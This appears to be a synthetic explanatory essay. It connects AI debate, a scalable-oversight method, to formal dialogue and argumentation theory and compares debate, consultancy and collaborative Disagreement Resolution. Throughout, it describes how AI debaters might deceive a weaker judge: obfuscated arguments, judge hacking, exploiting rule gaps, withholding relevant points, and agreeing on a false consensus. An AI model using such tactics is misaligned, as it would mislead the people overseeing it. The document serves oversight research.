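# Designing AI debate protocols with formal dialogue and argumentation theory

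## AI debate and the formal study of dialogue

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which debater earns a reward or which answer people accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with human debaters, with language models prompted to debate but not trained for it, and with language models trained by debating against themselves.

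Philosophers and logicians had been studying the rules of argument for decades before that. Their main tool is the dialogue game, a formal system that fixes which moves a speaker may make, how each move changes the speakers' commitments, when the exchange ends and who wins. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, traces the modern field to two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971, with forerunners in the Middle Ages. From the early 1990s, computer scientists took up the subject to model legal procedure, build tutoring programs and let software agents argue with one another.

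Anyone who sets up an AI debate has to write the kind of rules that dialogue theory studies, such as who speaks when, what counts as an answer, and what happens if a debater concedes. But few publications connect the two fields, so most claims about what dialogue theory implies for AI debate are inferences. They deserve less confidence than proofs or experiments about AI debate itself.

### The judge's problem

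Most methods for steering an AI system towards what people want depend at some point on a person's assessment of its behaviour. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can show the system what to do. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Most people could tell whether a robot had done a backflip, for example, though few could work out the joint movements it requires. For a third group of tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even when it comes with an explanation, because the answer may be too complicated or its flaw too subtle.

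A second AI system could point out the flaw. The person may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so another system would have to criticise the criticism, and that response might need checking too. In debate, two competing systems continue this process, attacking each other's arguments until the dispute is narrow enough for the person to decide. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, compares the human judge to a jury that hears rival expert witnesses.

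### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions. The 2018 paper suggests that victory should go to the agent "who said the most useful true thing".

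Its running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge might already feel ready to decide for Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a debater resigns, believing nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty does not end it, because the judge might feel certain before hearing about the passport.

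The debaters in this exchange follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, temperatures or the time of year. A debater that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be odd for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind debaters that are already trained and open with their best case. All the possible arguments form a tree far too large to show anyone, but a single path through it, picked by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole. Similarly, an amateur who can't assess a single move can judge which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play.

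A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, supports this intuition. It models the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can settle only the questions in the class P. If one debater can supply a statement x to support answering "yes" to a question q, the answer is "yes" when ∃x H(q, x), meaning that H accepts some x. This extends the questions H can settle to the larger class NP. With a second debater who replies y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins only if she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve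 with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for it to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. When n is large, no judge could test every number in that range. Alice must therefore also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice divides that half in the same way, and after about n rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, because Bob then has no false count to attack.

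The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. Their hope that debate will work in practice depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Training and answering

The proposal was meant for training a model through self-play, in which it improves by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go and chess. If honest arguments win, the model should learn to argue honestly, and the answers it states at step 2 should become trustworthy. After training, the user can ask a question and read the answer without running a debate.

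In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through proposer-critic debate. The model solves a mathematics problem as the proposer, Alice, and criticises the solution as the critic, Bob. A weaker judge model, which is not updated during training, reads both and votes eight times. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. The model learns from both roles at once.

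Many experiments use debate only to choose an answer and don't use the judge's verdict to train the debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, prompted language models to defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. They did not train the debaters, though in some runs they generated sixteen versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did not train their debaters either.

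The difference between prompting and training matters a lot to someone writing the rules. A prompted model exploits a gap in the rules only if it happens to find one, whereas training rewards the model whenever it finds a gap, so it learns to exploit that gap again. A rule that looks harmless in prompted debates may therefore fail under self-play.

The two uses also tend to differ in who chooses the debaters' answers. In the 2018 game the debaters choose their own, and Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, because they want to know whether being right helps a debater win.

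### Consultancy

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and a coin toss decides whether it is the correct or the incorrect one. The judge questions the consultant for as long as seems worthwhile and then gives a verdict. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge would see as much argument per round as in a debate.

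Consultancy was designed as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Raters who cannot tell true from false will teach a model to sound truthful. Consultancy makes this danger explicit because the expert is told to mislead the judge half the time. It also resembles everyday use of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position.

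Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss makes consultancy easy to beat, though. Real models are right more than half the time on many questions, but a judge who trusts a consultant with an assigned answer gets no benefit from that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and adds an open version in which the consultant chooses its own answer. A win for debate over the assigned version shows that an opponent helps against an expert told to deceive, but not how much an opponent adds to a model that is usually right.

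### Four premises

The argument that debate leads a judge to the truth needs four premises. Irving and colleagues compress them into their single claim about lies, but they can fail separately:

1. A false answer has a flaw, some particular point at which it is wrong.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The rules let the opponent bring the flaw out before the debate ends.
4. The judge recognises the flaw on seeing it.

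In the prime-counting debate, all four premises hold by construction. A false total implies a false count in one half, Bob has unlimited power to find it, Alice must divide whatever range Bob names, and the judge can test whether a number is prime. These premises are not guaranteed for ordinary questions, and the following sections examine them in turn.

The list mentions only false answers, but it also protects true ones. A debater that attacks a true answer must at some point say something false, and its opponent can then challenge that false objection in the same way. This protection lasts only while the opponent has turns left to reply.

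The first premise may not always hold. Suppose the debaters dispute the outcome of a simulation that contains random events. A dishonest debater can choose those events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The opponent then has no wrong step to point to, and Irving and colleagues doubt that it could always find other evidence that the result is misleading.

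The second depends on the debaters' skill and on the effort a search requires. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open assumption that the protocol excludes obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible effort.

Competitive debaters lose credit for every opposing point they leave unanswered, so a dishonest debater could exploit this convention by raising more points than anyone has time to refute. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues instead tell the judge to treat one demonstrated flaw as enough to defeat a debater, however many other arguments that debater has offered. This rule works for chains of reasoning, but less well for a conclusion that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, where refuting one piece proves little. For those cases, they suggest that debaters state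 their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

On the fourth point, people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be safe from refutation, especially if the refutation rests on facts that both debaters know but the judge does not accept. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a failure specific to model judges, some of which summarise the critic's speech as if it were testimony instead of checking it. During training, a debater may also learn judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors instead of through the better case.

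All four premises concern a single debate between competent opponents. Training also has to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing its strategy. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a separate claim that a developer would have to defend. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail to reach equilibrium. Both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to detect lies because there are none left to detect. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

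### The parts of a dialogue game

The third premise is about rules, which dialogue theory specifies. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* divides the study of argument into two branches. One studies which conclusions follow from a fixed body of conflicting information. The other, which includes dialogue games, studies argument as an exchange between parties, where the information is spread among the speakers and changes as they talk.

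The 2006 specification breaks a dialogue game into parts. The topic language contains the propositions that the parties argue about and their negations. The communication language contains the moves they can make, such as claiming a proposition or asking for reasons. The context is a fixed, consistent set of facts that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a lawsuit. The logic determines, among other things, whether a speaker's stated positions are consistent. Each dialogue also has a purpose, which for persuasion is to resolve a difference of opinion and is different for other kinds of dialogue, such as negotiation and inquiry.

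The protocol is a function that takes the context and the dialogue so far and returns the set of legal next moves. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. The protocol includes the rules about turns, which may allow more than one party to speak at once.

Commitment rules record what each speaker has publicly taken on. Write C(s) for the commitment store of speaker s, the propositions that s has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Prakken finds the following rules throughout the literature:

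- claim φ adds φ to C(s).
- why φ, a demand for reasons, leaves C(s) unchanged.
- concede φ adds φ to C(s).
- retract φ removes φ from C(s).
- φ since S, which offers the propositions in S as reasons for φ, adds at least the propositions in S. In some systems it adds φ as well.

A commitment store records what a speaker has committed to in the dialogue, whether or not the speaker believes it. If a defendant who knows he is guilty pleads innocence throughout the trial, the store records the plea. This suits AI debate because anyone can read the transcript, even though there is no simple way to tell what a model believes.

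Finally, outcome rules determine who wins and who loses. Prakken distinguishes two kinds of system by their outcome rules. In pure persuasion, the outcome depends only on the parties' commitments. The proponent of a topic t wins exactly when t is in the commitment store of every proponent and opponent, and the opponent wins exactly when t is in none of these stores. In conflict resolution, a party can lose while still holding its position. The standard example is a trial, where the court can convict a suspect who never stops denying the charge.

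AI debate is a conflict resolution dialogue because the judge's verdict decides the outcome. Pure persuasion would not work with debaters trained to win, because under its rules a party loses only by giving up the topic or conceding it. A debater that cares only about winning would never do either, so the dialogue would continue without a result. A judge can settle the debate, but the result then depends on a third party's judgement, which is the fourth premise again.

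The list deliberately leaves out strategy. The rules determine which moves a player may make, but not how to play well. Prakken defines a strategy as a function that picks a move for every legal dialogue in which it is the player's turn, and treats it as a property of the player. In AI debate, likewise, designers write the protocol and the outcome rule, and training finds the strategy. If the strategy is dishonest, designers can change the rules, the judge or the training, but they cannot write the strategy themselves.

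### Paul and Olga

Prakken illustrates this with a short dialogue about a car. Paul says that his car is safe, and Olga asks why. He answers that it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one but denies that this makes the car safe. When Paul asks why not, she cites recent newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul agrees that the newspapers say so, but adds that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car's maximum speed is very high, and Paul concedes.

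The table lists the moves, with P for Paul and O for Olga. "Newspaper" stands for the proposition that newspapers have reported the fault, and "reliable" for the proposition that newspapers are reliable on such things.

| Move | In notation | Answers | Speaker's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | claim safe | – | safe |
| O2 | why safe | P1 | none |
| P3 | safe since airbag | O2 | safe, airbag |
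| O4 | concede airbag | P3 | airbag |
| O5 | claim ¬safe | P3 | airbag, ¬safe |
| P6 | why ¬safe | O5 | safe, airbag |
| O7 | ¬safe since newspaper | P6 | airbag, ¬safe, newspaper |
| P8 | concede newspaper | O7 | safe, airbag, newspaper |
| P9 | so what since ¬reliable | O7 | safe, airbag, newspaper, ¬reliable |
| O10 | ¬safe since high speed | P6 | airbag, ¬safe, newspaper, high speed |
| P11 | retract safe | O2 | airbag, newspaper, ¬reliable |

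Up to O4, Paul makes a claim, Olga challenges it, and he supports it with a reason that she accepts as true. Her concession covers only the airbag and leaves the question of safety open. At O5 she goes beyond doubt and takes a position of her own, ¬safe, which Paul can now challenge. He does so at P6, and she has to supply a reason.

In P8, Paul concedes that the newspapers reported the fault, but not that airbags have it, which the store treats as a separate claim. In P9, he attacks the step from the report to the conclusion. Logicians call this an undercutting attack, which denies that the reason supports the conclusion but does not argue for the opposite conclusion. A rebutting attack, such as Olga's case for ¬safe, argues for the opposite conclusion.

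Olga never answers P9. At O10 she returns to Paul's challenge at P6 and gives a different reason, saying nothing more about the newspapers. Paul then retracts at P11. In Prakken's list of typical replies, a speaker answers "why φ" with either reasons or a retraction, so P11 amounts to a second and final answer to Olga's opening question.

At the end, neither commitment store contains "safe", and Olga wins under pure persuasion. Paul has stopped maintaining that the car is safe, but he has not accepted that it is unsafe. The record also shows that he changed his position because of the argument about speed. He had undercut Olga's point about newspapers, and she did not defend it. A listener who remembered only the general drift might still worry about airbags.

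Paul chose to surrender, though the rules allowed him to continue and a better player might have done so. He could have challenged the premise about speed, or replied that a high maximum speed does not make a car dangerous at ordinary speeds.

### An AI debate in the same notation

The 2018 holiday debate translates quite well into formal dialogue moves. Alice claims Alaska, and Bob claims Bali. Alice then argues "¬Bali since passport late", and Bob undercuts her argument with "so what since expedited service". Each move has an obvious target, and resignation takes the place of retraction.

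The protocols that experimenters now use look different. Carro and colleagues give each debater one of two statements, for instance that American policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market in supersonic flight, or that it was confined to exploratory research. Both debaters write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, in at most 100 words. After three rounds the judge chooses. With S and T for the reasons each side gives, the debate runs as follows:

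| Round | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | market since S₁ | research since T₁ |
| 2 | market since S₂ | research since T₂ |
| 3 | market since S₃ | research since T₃ |

The judge then picks "market" or "research". Khan and colleagues used nearly the same arrangement, with three simultaneous rounds and 150 words per argument. Much of this arrangement is exact, including the number of rounds, the turns, the length of arguments and who decides. Khan and colleagues also supply something like a context, because a program marks each quotation that matches the story word for word and the judge is told to trust only those, though what a genuine quotation proves is still open to dispute. But the communication language has only one kind of move. Debaters can write anything in their 100 or 150 words, including questions and admissions, but no rule gives these any effect.

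Concession is the clearest case. Carro and colleagues use prompts that forbid a debater to concede or abandon its assigned statement and require its arguments to follow one consistent line. They explain that models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. A prompt that Khan and colleagues use for revising arguments likewise tells the debater to rewrite any accidental concessions. The bans keep a contest going for the judge to assess, but they also discard information, because a debater's attempt to concede is evidence the judge could use. Neither prompt distinguishes conceding the topic from conceding a premise, as Olga did with the airbag. Disputants concede premises to narrow a disagreement to the part that matters. An exception is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), whose protocol has the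 experts settle their differences step by step so that the judge can check the agreement they reach.

Debate also has no move for retracting a claim. If debater A relies on some fact in round 1 and never mentions it again after an attack, the transcript does not show whether A has withdrawn it. One judge may count the point as lost, while another may still give A credit for it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) argues that consistency should favour whoever describes the world as it is, and calls commitments apparently critical to debate's success. A debater that can silently drop a failed point escapes some of the pressure to be consistent.

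A debater may write "why?", but its opponent can ignore the question without a fixed penalty. When anyone has the power to challenge, it tends to be the judge. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge comments between rounds and may place burdens on the debaters. Khan and colleagues tried an interactive version whose criteria include points for satisfying the judge's questions but not for answering the opponent's. Consultancy has a more recognisable dialogue structure than debate. The judge asks "why" and the consultant answers "since", with the judge acting as both opponent and third party.

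There is also no record of which move answers which. An argument in round 2 may address everything in round 1 or none of it, and the judge has to work out the links. Because turns are simultaneous, neither debater can reply to what the other writes in round 3, the final round, so a false claim that first appears there goes unchallenged. Sequential turns would let only one side reply, and Carro and colleagues avoided them because earlier work had found that judges tended to favour the second speaker.

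Language models can work with the missing moves. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes PERSUASIO, a system that takes its moves, replies and commitment rules from Prakken. One model classifies each sentence of a debater's text as a claim, a challenge, a reason, a concession or a retraction, and the system updates the commitment stores to match. The dialogue ends when a debater concedes the opponent's original claim or withdraws their own. Classification adds a source of error, since the model could record a polite "fair enough, but" as a concession.

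## Persuasion and inquiry: what the debaters are trying to do

Paul and Olga ask each other for reasons because each hopes to change the other's mind. Two doctors comparing notes on a patient might ask the same questions without caring whose view prevails. Both conversations could follow the same rules about moves and commitments and differ only in what the speakers want. Irving and colleagues set up AI debate so that each debater tries to win. Other researchers think the two systems should look for the answer together, and some have tested the idea.

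### Six types of dialogue

In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by the situation they start from, the goal the participants share and what each participant wants individually. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, reprint their scheme:

| Type | Starts from | Shared goal | Each participant's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
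| Persuasion | conflicting points of view | resolve the conflict by argument | persuade the other |
| Inquiry | general ignorance | growth of knowledge and agreement | find a proof or destroy one |
| Negotiation | conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | make a deal | get the most for oneself |
| Deliberation | a need for action | reach a decision | influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | one person's ignorance | spread knowledge and reveal positions | gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
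| Eristic (quarrelling) | conflict and antagonism | reach a provisional accommodation | strike the other party and win in onlookers' eyes |

In persuasion, both parties want to settle the disagreement, each in its own favour. Prakken's outcome rules make two-party persuasion a zero-sum game, so whenever one party wins, the other loses. A winner must not have changed its point of view, so a winning proponent is still committed to the topic and a winning opponent still is not. Prakken suggests that being zero-sum may be the main feature that separates persuasion from inquiry, deliberation and information-seeking.

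Participants in an inquiry start from an open problem and succeed or fail together, since success requires everyone to agree on the conclusion. Someone whose argument turns out to be wrong loses nothing, because finding the error helps the whole group. The premises should be better established than the conclusion, so the rules generally don't permit retraction. In a later version of the table, Walton has inquiry start from a need for proof and adds discovery as a separate type of dialogue.

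### An inquiry between two agents

In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter designed a formal inquiry dialogue for two software agents. They had medicine in mind, where people with different knowledge have to combine it to make a decision, but privacy may prevent them from sharing everything they know.

Each agent has a finite set of beliefs, Σ₁ or Σ₂, consisting of facts and if-then rules. Any belief may be mistaken, and each is numbered by strength, with 1 the strongest. An argument is a minimal consistent set of beliefs from which a claim follows, and it is only as strong as its weakest belief.

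The agents have three moves: open a dialogue on a topic, assert an argument, and close. Asserting an argument adds its supporting beliefs to the speaker's commitment store, and the other agent can then use them in its own arguments. Agents cannot retract what they assert, so the stores only grow.

The agents use these moves in two kinds of dialogue. In a warrant inquiry, they test whether a claim survives the objections to it. They build a tree with an argument for the claim at the root and, below each argument, the arguments that defeat it. An argument with nothing below it stands, and any other argument stands only if every argument directly below it falls. In an argument inquiry, the agents build the arguments themselves. The topic is a rule, such as "if a and b, then c", and the agents try to support each of a, b and c. If one of them knows another rule that would establish a, it can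 open a further dialogue on that rule, and so on.

Most dialogue systems stop at the rules, but Black and Hunter also specify how the agents play. Under their exhaustive strategy, an agent works down this list at every turn:

1. If it can legally assert an argument built from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments, it does so.
2. If it cannot, but knows a relevant rule that nobody has opened a dialogue about, it opens one.
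3. If it can do neither, it closes.

The dialogue ends when both agents close, one right after the other. One close is not enough, because the other agent may still have something to add, which may give the first agent something new to say. The agents have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat an assertion or reopen a topic, so the dialogue always ends.

One of Black and Hunter's examples concerns a mammogram, though they warn readers not to rely on its medical content. The patient's agent believes that she has breast pain (strength 1), that the pain is non-cyclical (1) and that she is pregnant (2). The surgeon's agent has one rule that non-cyclical breast pain calls for a mammogram (3) and another that a pregnant patient should not have a mammogram (1).

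The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry into whether the patient should have a mammogram. The patient's agent has no rule that connects its facts to mammograms, so it makes a close move. The surgeon's agent then opens an argument inquiry on the rule about pain. The patient's agent asserts the two facts about pain, and the surgeon's agent combines them with the rule into an argument for the mammogram. Next it opens an argument inquiry on the rule about pregnancy, learns that the patient is pregnant, and asserts an argument against the mammogram. The argument against wins because it has strength 2, the argument for has strength 3, and lower numbers are stronger. The dialogue ends after 17 moves with no warrant for the mammogram. Neither agent could have settled the question alone, since the patient's agent had only facts and the surgeon's agent had only rules.

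Black and Hunter prove that their dialogues are sound and complete relative to a single imaginary agent that holds all the beliefs in Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. An argument inquiry yields only arguments that this agent could build (soundness) and all of those that bear on the topic (completeness). In a warrant inquiry, the two agents build the same tree as the imaginary agent would, so they reach the same verdict as it would on the argument at the root.

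The benchmark is the agents' joint beliefs, which may be false. If the patient's record wrongly lists a pregnancy, the agents will reach the wrong conclusion and the theorem will still hold. Pooling beliefs is also ideal only when the agents are equals. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant, where the best answer may be the one the consultant would reach alone.

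The guarantee depends on agents making nothing up and withholding nothing relevant, which the strategy requires but the protocol does not. The protocol's rules refer only to the public record, so they can't exclude invented beliefs, and they always allow an agent to close. Suppose the surgeon's agent had wanted the mammogram to go ahead. Once it had its argument and the patient's agent had closed, it could have closed too without raising the rule about pregnancy. Every move would have been legal, and the mammogram would have come out as warranted.

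Black and Hunter remark that Prakken's persuasion dialogues look very similar to their warrant inquiries. They think the difference between persuasion and inquiry is in how the agents choose among the legal moves. In a trained AI debate, the reward shapes those choices, so it seems a designer could copy the rules of an inquiry exactly and still get persuasion by rewarding whichever agent wins.

### Which type is an AI debate?

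Walton and Krabbe classify debate as a mixture of persuasion and quarrelling, held before a third party whom the speakers also want to influence. AI debate fits this description fairly well, except that the debaters gain only from winning the judge's verdict, not from persuading each other.

The people who run the debate are closer to inquirers, because they want an answer they don't have. In Walton and Krabbe's scheme, the participants share the goal of the dialogue. In AI debate, the goal is the designer's, and the debaters serve it only as far as their rewards lead them to. Walton and Macagno accept that one type of dialogue can be embedded in another if it helps the outer dialogue progress, as when negotiators stop to look up a safety standard. The people who run an AI debate embed a contest in their own inquiry, hoping it will help them find the answer.

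A consultant with an assigned answer is trying to persuade, although consultancy looks like an expert consultation, which Walton and Macagno class as information-seeking. They consider it a fallacious strategy for one party to pursue a different type of dialogue from the one both are supposed to be having.

### Assigned and chosen positions

Walton and Krabbe consider a conflict resolved when all the parties share a point of view. If the rules assign opposite answers and forbid concessions, the debaters cannot resolve their conflict in this sense. A debater that has run out of good reasons must also keep giving bad ones, and the judge cannot easily tell it from a debater that still has good reasons.

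Letting debaters choose their answers avoids forcing anyone to defend a falsehood, but it doesn't make their errors easier to spot. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared consultants that were assigned an answer with consultants that chose their own. Judges did about equally well either way when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but when it argued for an incorrect one, they did worse if the consultant had chosen it. This is probably because the wrong answers a strong model chooses tend to be tempting ones, which also tempt a weaker judge. The study also tested an open debate in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. It left the fully open version, in which both may choose the same answer, for later work.

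A debater that can choose its side may also pick the one the judge already favours. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models on questions with no agreed answer. Of 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, they kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. They asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its belief. They then described a judge who leaned against that belief and asked the model which side it would prefer to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge.

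A different model judged the debates, with instructions to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when the researchers asked another model to compare individual arguments, it preferred those that debaters had written against their own beliefs, judging them clearer and more relevant.

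The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In debates with simultaneous turns, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If debaters and judge tend to share beliefs, a debater defending its own belief is usually defending the judge's too. It would then win more often even if sincerity made no difference and its arguments were weaker. Carro and colleagues also describe their measure of belief as relatively weak, and they could not test whether debate brought the judge closer to the truth because the questions have no correct answers.

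### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, dropped both the fixed positions and the contest. They took the idea from mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of ruling on it. Two AI experts, the consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, they go through these steps:

1. Each reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, the disputed premise, inference or sub-question behind the disagreement.
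2. Each revises its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. They stop if they now agree. Otherwise they repeat the process, for up to five turns.

The judge takes no part in the discussion but reads the transcript and gives the final answer. The analysis covers cases where one consultant starts with the correct answer and the other with a wrong one. The discussion can then end in a truth consensus, where both hold the correct answer, an agreement trap, where both hold the wrong one, or a disagreement collapse, where they still disagree when the turns run out. Debate, as Jiang and colleagues define it, always ends in disagreement collapse because neither side may switch.

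In Disagreement Resolution, the consultants start from conflicting views, as in persuasion, but they have the shared aim of an inquiry. A consultant that adopts the other's answer is in effect conceding that answer and retracting its own in a single move.

#### The calibration assumption

The paper's third theorem is that Disagreement Resolution makes the judge at least as accurate as debate does if the judge is weak enough and both consultants are "reasonably calibrated". Jiang and colleagues assume that in debate, a judge with no ability of its own chooses at random between the two answers, so a very weak judge has an accuracy of about 1/2.

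For Disagreement Resolution, calibration is measured by the Brier score, β = E[(Z − p)²], where Z is 1 if the consultant's current answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the consultant's confidence. A consultant that is wrong but at least 50% confident has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the probability that it is wrong is at most 4β. The probability that either consultant is wrong is at most 8β, so the two consultants reach a truth consensus with probability at least 1 − 8β.

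This reasoning works if p is the consultant's confidence in the answer it currently holds, which appears to be what the experiments recorded. But the formal definition makes p its confidence in the correct answer. The proof then fails, because a consultant certain of the wrong answer would have p = 0 and Z = 0, a perfect score.

The assumption is also much stronger than the word "calibrated" suggests. A forecaster who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but has β = 0.24, which makes 1 − 8β negative. To guarantee better than a coin toss, β has to be below 0.0625, so the consultants must be both confident and nearly always right. The experiments scored high confidence as 0.75, so even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would get exactly 0.0625. The measured scores were between 0.068 and 0.135 when a consultant kept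 or adopted the correct answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when it kept or adopted the wrong one. These are all above 0.0625, so the theorem doesn't guarantee better than a coin toss in the experiments, and their results have to be judged without it.

#### The results

Jiang and colleagues used three sets of difficult multiple-choice questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and part of Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one consultant was right. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. As a further comparison, the judge read arguments from two consultants that never interacted. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

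| Consultants | Judge alone | Separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Stronger consultant's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Both pairs | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Judge accuracy was 62.1% with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate, and Disagreement Resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. Part of that lead arises because judges were less accurate when they read a debate than when they read two separate cases. Disagreement Resolution beat the separate cases by about five points.

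A judge that always believed the stronger consultant would have done slightly better, at 64.6%, but in practice it might not know which consultant was stronger. To check whether the gain came only from one consultant being stronger, Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right on about half of them. Disagreement Resolution then beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations.

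The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted their consensus in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants had agreed on the right answer, and roughly a third of the discussions must have ended in agreement traps. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Disagreement Resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the two stronger groups.

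### The case for keeping the contest

Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is dishonest.

A defender of debate would dispute the word "similarly". Suppose one consultant is honest and the other wants the judge to accept a false answer. In a debate, the honest consultant can keep objecting until its turns run out, but in Disagreement Resolution the dishonest one can win by persuading it. The judge then sees two consultants in agreement and, if it behaves like the judges in the experiment, almost always accepts what they say.

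The objection is stronger for training, which Jiang and colleagues did not attempt. If both consultants earn a reward when the judge accepts their consensus, they can agree on anything the judge will accept, and neither gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A zero-sum reward gives each a reason to expose them. Kenton and colleagues found that training against an opponent limited rewards and prevented the collapse in accuracy they saw without one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees in dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does. These guarantees don't require a cooperative opponent, but they cover only sufficiently stable problems.

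A theoretical argument for collaboration faces a related difficulty. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that collaborating debaters serve the judge better than competing ones. It defines a collaborating debater's utility as the information its message adds about the correct answer, given the question and the discussion so far. Debaters with this utility would be very useful, but a trainer would already have to know the correct answer to reward them for it directly.

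Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) recommends treating bare consensus among such models as close to uninformative, though this is a modelling assumption, not a theorem. Pairing models from different developers, as Jiang and colleagues did, may reduce the problem, but their consultants still fell into many agreement traps.

All the judges in the comparison were AI models. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but had mixed results with weaker AI judges, so debate might have done better against Disagreement Resolution if people had judged.

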